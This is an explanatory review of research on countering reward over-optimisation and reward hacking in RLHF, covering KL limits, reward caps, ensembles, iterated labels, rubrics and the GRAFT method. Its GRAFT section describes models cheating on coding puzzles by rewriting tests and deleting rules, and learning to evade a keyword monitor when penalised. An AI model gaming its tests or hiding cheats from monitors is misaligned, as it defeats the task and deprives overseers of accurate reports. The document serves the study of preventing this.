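Developers can counter over-optimisation by limiting how far the policy moves, making the reward harder to exploit, or removing what the policy learned by exploiting it. Most of these remedies have worked in at least one controlled experiment, usually with small models and a larger model in place of human judges. The experiments used different policies, rewards and tests, so their results can't be used to rank the remedies.

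### Limiting the optimisation

Early stopping requires the fewest resources of any remedy. During training, the developer tests checkpoints with a judge they trust more than the learned reward, and keeps the best one. A KL budget stops training once the model has moved a set distance from the initial model, measured by KL divergence. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the KL penalty worked only as a form of early stopping. The 2026 rule for choosing a budget depends on a quantity that developers can't readily measure.

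Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a formula that could locate the peak before training begins. The reference model writes many answers, and both the proxy and a trusted judge score them. If R is the proxy score and G the judge's score, the optimal policy at penalty weight β has an expected gold reward of

E\*[G] = E₀[ G exp(R/β) ] / E₀[ exp(R/β) ]

where both averages on the right run over the reference model's answers. When they estimated the gain in the proxy score itself, fewer than a thousand answers per prompt were usually enough. The gold reward is harder to forecast because the damage can come from very rare answers. In the earlier example, one answer in a thousand was padded. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no padded ones, and the forecast would then show no decline at all. PPO also falls well short of the optimal policy, so its gold reward may peak at a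 different KL.

When the reward is a sum of several scores, a developer can limit each one separately. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, found that each component has its own point beyond which raising it makes answers worse, and that correlations between components move these points. Their method sets a ceiling θᵢ for each component and adjusts the component's weight during training. In a simple version, the weight is 1 − μᵢ, and after each batch

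μᵢ ← max( 0, μᵢ + η (R̄ᵢ − θᵢ) )

where R̄ᵢ is the component's average score and η is a step size. If the average stays above the ceiling, μᵢ keeps rising. At μᵢ = 1 the component has no influence, and above 1 the policy gains reward by lowering it. This kept each score in its useful range and improved the results of separate evaluations. The developer still needs a trusted measure of quality to find the ceilings.

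Another option is to cap the reward. In the example with padded answers, the proxy gave 0 to ordinary answers, 1 to good ones and 2 to padded ones that deserved −1, and the gold reward never rose above 0.49. If every score above 1 is replaced with 1, good and padded answers earn the same reward. Training then raises their probabilities by the same factor, so padded answers remain only 1% of the two groups combined. As the KL penalty weakens, the gold reward rises towards 0.98 and never falls. The cap works this well only because it is at or below the score where the proxy stops being reliable. A real cap would also hide the difference between good and excellent answers.

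Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use a smooth limit instead:

R′ = σ( R(x, y) − R(x, y₀) )

where y₀ is an answer from the reference model. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the new answer beats the reference answer, so it always lies between 0 and 1, and raising an already high score gains little. They trained models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares answers, their method's win rate was at least 5 percentage points higher than those of competing methods. It also resisted reward hacking through two full passes over the data.

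The formula helps less in the padded-answer example. If the reference answer scores 0.1, the three kinds of answer receive rewards of 0.48, 0.71 and 0.87. The best achievable gold reward rises from 0.49 to about 0.65, but padded answers still receive the highest reward, so training still collapses if the penalty is weak enough.

### Combining several reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons often make different mistakes. An ensemble scores each answer with several models and combines the results, as in this example with invented scores:

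| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.37 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| Answer B | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.30 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.22 |

The mean and the median rank A first. The minimum ranks B first, and so does the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises disagreement. These last two, more cautious rules are right if model 3's low score reflects a real flaw in A, but they reject the better answer if model 3 is wrong.

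Taking the minimum makes sense only if the models' scores are on the same scale, and Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee this. If model 3 added 3 points to every answer to this prompt, its training loss would stay the same, but the minimum would become 1.9 for A and 1.3 for B, and the ranking would reverse. The mean would rise by 1 for both answers and still favour A. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes the scale by adding a small penalty, η( r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) )², to the loss, which pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

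Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested conservative ensembles of reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold reward model to supply the labels. The ensembles practically eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling, and prevented it in PPO when combined with a small KL penalty.

Eisenstein and colleagues then used human-labelled comparisons and found clear limits. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On Reddit summaries, the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers from the same 16 more than half the time, so similar accuracy on test data doesn't mean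 two models will steer a policy the same way.

Using an ensemble of five reward models instead of one improved the summaries selected by best-of-n sampling. A larger reward model scored the selected summaries above the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five pretraining runs. Averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the minimum was generally worse, so the benefit came more from variety among the models than from combining their scores cautiously.

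PPO moved the policy much further, and over-optimisation returned. When scored by the larger reward model, quality fell most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles from different pretraining runs. However, the larger model had been trained on the same comparisons. Over-optimisation appeared greater when the judge was PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen them.

Ensembles fail when all their members share an error. Suppose answer C is a bulleted list that deserves about 0.9, but every model adds a point for the list format. Its scores are 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, while B still gets 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2. C beats B on both the mean (1.9 to 1.3) and the minimum (1.8 to 1.2). The standard deviation is 0.08 for both answers, so the spread of scores doesn't reveal the error.

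About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness comparisons contained lists. After PPO with an ensemble, about 50% of the policy's answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source, while policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. The reward models in each ensemble had learned similar biases from the same comparisons and applied them in the same way to unfamiliar text.

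The 2026 theory explains both the benefit and the failure. Each model's score can be written as G + b + eᵢ, where G is the gold reward, b is the error the models share and eᵢ is model i's random error. Averaging n models leaves G + b unchanged but shrinks the standard deviation of the random error as 1/√n, so with five models it is 0.45 times that of a single model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gold reward of the optimised policy converges at the same rate. Its limit is the gold reward of a policy trained on G if the models are right on average, and of a policy trained on G + b otherwise.

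The theorem doesn't specify how many models are enough. Its underlying bound contains a constant that can be as large as exp(2R_max/β)/β, where R_max is the largest possible score. With scores of at most 1 and β = 0.1, the constant can reach about 5 billion. The paper also includes no experiments with ensembles.

Developers can target a shared error directly, but only if they have identified it. ODIN, a 2024 method, trains a reward model with two outputs, one of which absorbs the effect of response length. It discards the length output before reinforcement learning.

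Running five reward models on every rollout also takes a lot of compute. In *WARM* (2024), Ramé and colleagues averaged the parameters of several reward models, which left only one model to run. On a summarisation task, a policy trained with the averaged model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. Averaging only works if the models start from the same pretrained network, and Eisenstein's results suggest that such models share more of their errors.

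### Collecting new labels as the policy changes

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy improves because it learns from the initial policy's answers, most of which are low quality. The direct remedy, which Anthropic used in 2022, is to have people compare the current policy's answers and then retrain the reward model on those comparisons.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of retraining. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied 1,000 new comparisons in each round. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. Nearly all the results came from eight random seeds, more than most studies in this field use.

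With the first round's reward model, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL if each round restarted from the supervised model. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all four rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. A reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the first one, which was also trained on 1,000, so the improvement must have come partly from labelling answers that were more relevant.

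The gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that they diverged again at high KL in every round, which the average scores did not fully show.

They also tried reusing the earlier reward models instead of the earlier data. Averaging the models' scores or parameters worked about as well as using only the newest reward model. With 160-million-parameter reward models, ensembles did better and came close to pooling all the comparisons.

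Retraining the reward model did not reliably repair a policy that was already over-optimised. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final parameters led to steady improvement, but the most over-optimised runs still did not recover. These results strongly support early stopping, even when new labels are coming. Restarting from the supervised model was safest, although it discards the previous round's policy training.

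New labels correct only the errors that the judges can detect. The gold model in this experiment was not subject to fatigue or time pressure, unlike the hurried evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues. Each round of labelling also takes time and money, so some developers have looked for rewards that don't depend on new human comparisons.

### Changing the source of the reward

When the reward comes from a rubric, a language model checks the answer against each written criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. For a medical question, the criteria might be a warning to seek urgent care (weight 5), a correct dose (3) and plain language (1). An answer with the warning and plain language but the wrong dose scores 6/9, or 0.67. A rubric makes the standard visible and gives no explicit credit for irrelevant features such as length. However, anything missing from the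 list earns nothing, and a policy may learn to mention every item without handling any of them well.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared rubric rewards with rewards from a judge that gave each answer one overall rating. The rubric-trained policy scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so its scores would not reveal a policy that had learned to satisfy checklists. The comparison shows that rubrics can give a better training signal, but it does not show that they prevent over-optimisation in a long training run.

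A judge that reasons in writing before giving a score can catch mistakes that a single-number reward model misses, and in the *ScalePRM* experiments such a judge gave better results than answer checks alone. However, Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that replacing people with an AI judge makes the policy optimise for another model's approximation of human values. The policy can then learn to exploit the judge's errors, as in the case where stock opening phrases alone earned full marks.

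Verifiable rewards replace judgement with a program that checks the answer. This removes the preference for flattery or confident wording, but it adds loopholes in the checking program. The rewards also don't depend on how the policy reached its answer, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning scores as high as a sound proof. Even a perfect checker doesn't prevent overfitting. In one run by Qi and colleagues with exact answer checks, accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked and then clearly fell. Many useful tasks, such as giving advice, have no answer that a program can check.

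Most recent developers therefore mix rewards, and how they combine them matters. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a learned model gives up to 3 for style. If the program adds the scores, a wrong answer with perfect style gets 3, while a correct answer with a style score of 1 gets 2. If it multiplies them, the wrong answer gets 0 and the correct one gets 1. Multiplication stops the policy from trading correctness for style, but it gives no signal on problems that the policy never solves.

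Two other remedies leave the learned reward's errors in place. Developers can train the policy on the weaker reward for less time, as DeepSeek did by using learned preference rewards only at the end of R1's training. They can also check some of the final answers, as in the *Stop Summation* experiments.

### Containing what the policy learns from cheating

Developers often run a monitor, such as a language model or a keyword search, over the policy's rollouts to flag cheating. If they also lower the reward of flagged rollouts, the monitor becomes part of the reward, and the policy can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

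Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use a method called GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning). Rollouts that the monitor flags keep their full reward, but the resulting updates go to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training.

GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two groups of new neurons, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter, to every layer. Both are active while the policy generates rollouts. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters, while flagged rollouts update only the forget adapter, with its gradient doubled. The released model omits the forget adapter.

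Advantages are computed with a modified form of GRPO that leaves flagged rollouts out of the group average. Suppose a group contains a flagged cheat with a reward of 1, an honest solution with a reward of 1 and two failures with rewards of 0. Subtracting the average of the three unflagged rewards (1/3) and dividing by the standard deviation of all four (0.5) gives the cheat and the honest solution advantages of +1.33 each, and the failures −0.67 each. Only the three unflagged advantages affect the retain adapter, and they add up to zero, as the advantages in an ordinary group do.

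Because the released model will run without the forget adapter, training also includes some rollouts that use only the retain adapter. These come from an "anchor" environment, ideally one in which cheating is impossible.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to solve a number puzzle by writing an arithmetic expression as code and returning it with a test function. The reward depended on passing the returned test, so the model could cheat by rewriting the test to accept any answer, deleting the rule that each number may appear only once, or swapping in an easier problem. The monitor caught every test rewritten to accept any answer, but none of the other cheats.

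| Training method | Cheating afterwards |
|---|---|
| No intervention | Most rollouts, mainly by rewriting the test |
| Penalty on flagged rollouts | About 26%, by deleting the rule |
| Two adapters, both updated by every rollout | About 22% |
| GRAFT | Almost none |

A developer who trusted the monitor would have seen no cheating in the model trained with penalties. GRAFT also improved honest performance. On a version of the puzzle with no opportunity to cheat, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's, roughly matching the best alternative.

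Before the researchers removed the forget adapter, the GRAFT model rewrote the test in up to 38% of rollouts. It hardly ever used the cheats that the monitor missed, probably because rewriting the test already earned full reward. Penalising the detected cheat makes the missed ones the easiest way to earn reward.

Ward and colleagues also trained a 135-million-parameter model on six toy tasks. In one, the model answered simple questions and earned a small bonus for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor didn't flag "indeed", so a penalty taught the model to use it every time. GRAFT reduced cheating more than any other method tested across the six tasks, but models trained with it often learned the intended task less well than models trained with penalties. Without the anchor rollouts, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two tasks and below the starting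 model's in a third.

A larger test used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. Qwen3-32B was trained to imitate recorded attempts at programming tasks, half of which contained cheating, and GRAFT used labels for only a fifth of the cheating attempts. When a prompt later told the models to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while the untrained model and a model trained only on honest attempts cheated on about 30%. The researchers note that refusing such an instruction isn't always desirable. Without the prompt, most methods led to cheating on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so the test barely distinguished them. Each method also had only one training run.

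The method can fail if the policy cheats in every rollout, because there are then no honest solutions to learn from. Deleting the forget adapter may also remove useful skills that were learned there. And if the examples the monitor flags have too little in common with the cheats it misses, deleting the adapter may leave those cheats in place.

The evidence for GRAFT is still narrow. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same work, states that the experiments cover only small models and simple monitors. The reinforcement learning tasks each needed a single answer, and the researchers chose tasks where penalties were known to fail. The main experiment also used a program to calculate the reward, so GRAFT's effect on the subtler biases of a learned reward model is unknown. Excessive flattery, for example,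 is harder for a monitor to flag than a rewritten test.

GRAFT also needs examples of cheating. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a version that starts one adapter from an estimated direction for cheating instead of using labelled rollouts. This version suppressed about 63% of cheating, while versions that used labels suppressed nearly all of it.

Published results from full-scale training rarely isolate one remedy. Anthropic says that monitoring and reducing reward hacking get harder as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to repair or remove environments that reward bad behaviour. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Developers change many parts of training between models, so a drop like this doesn't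 show which remedy caused it.

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost | Unresolved weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping or a KL budget | Quality peaks and then falls in many experiments | Trusted tests during training | The peak is hard to locate in advance |
| Limited or reshaped rewards | Win rate at least 5 points above competing methods (Fu and colleagues) | Little computation, but tests to set the limits | Errors within the limits remain |
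| Ensembles | Win rate of 90%, against 85.3% for one model (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Several reward models to train and run | Errors that all the models share |
| Averaged parameters | 79.4% win rate against a policy trained with one reward model (Ramé and colleagues) | Several models to train, one to run | Errors that all the models share |
| New labels each round | Gold reward stayed positive at high KL by round four (Wolf and colleagues) | Repeated labelling and training | Gains fade, and the judges' own errors remain |
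| Rubrics and reasoning judges | Up to about 30% relative gain on HealthBench (Gunjal and colleagues) | Writing criteria and running the judge | Missing criteria and judges that the policy can fool |
| Verifiable rewards | Answer checks on a tenth of problems reduced hacking (*Stop Summation*) | Writing and auditing the checks | Loopholes, and tasks with no checkable answer |
| GRAFT | Almost no cheating, against about 26% with penalties (Ward and colleagues) | A monitor, extra parameters and anchor rollouts | Untested with large-scale reinforcement learning or learned rewards |
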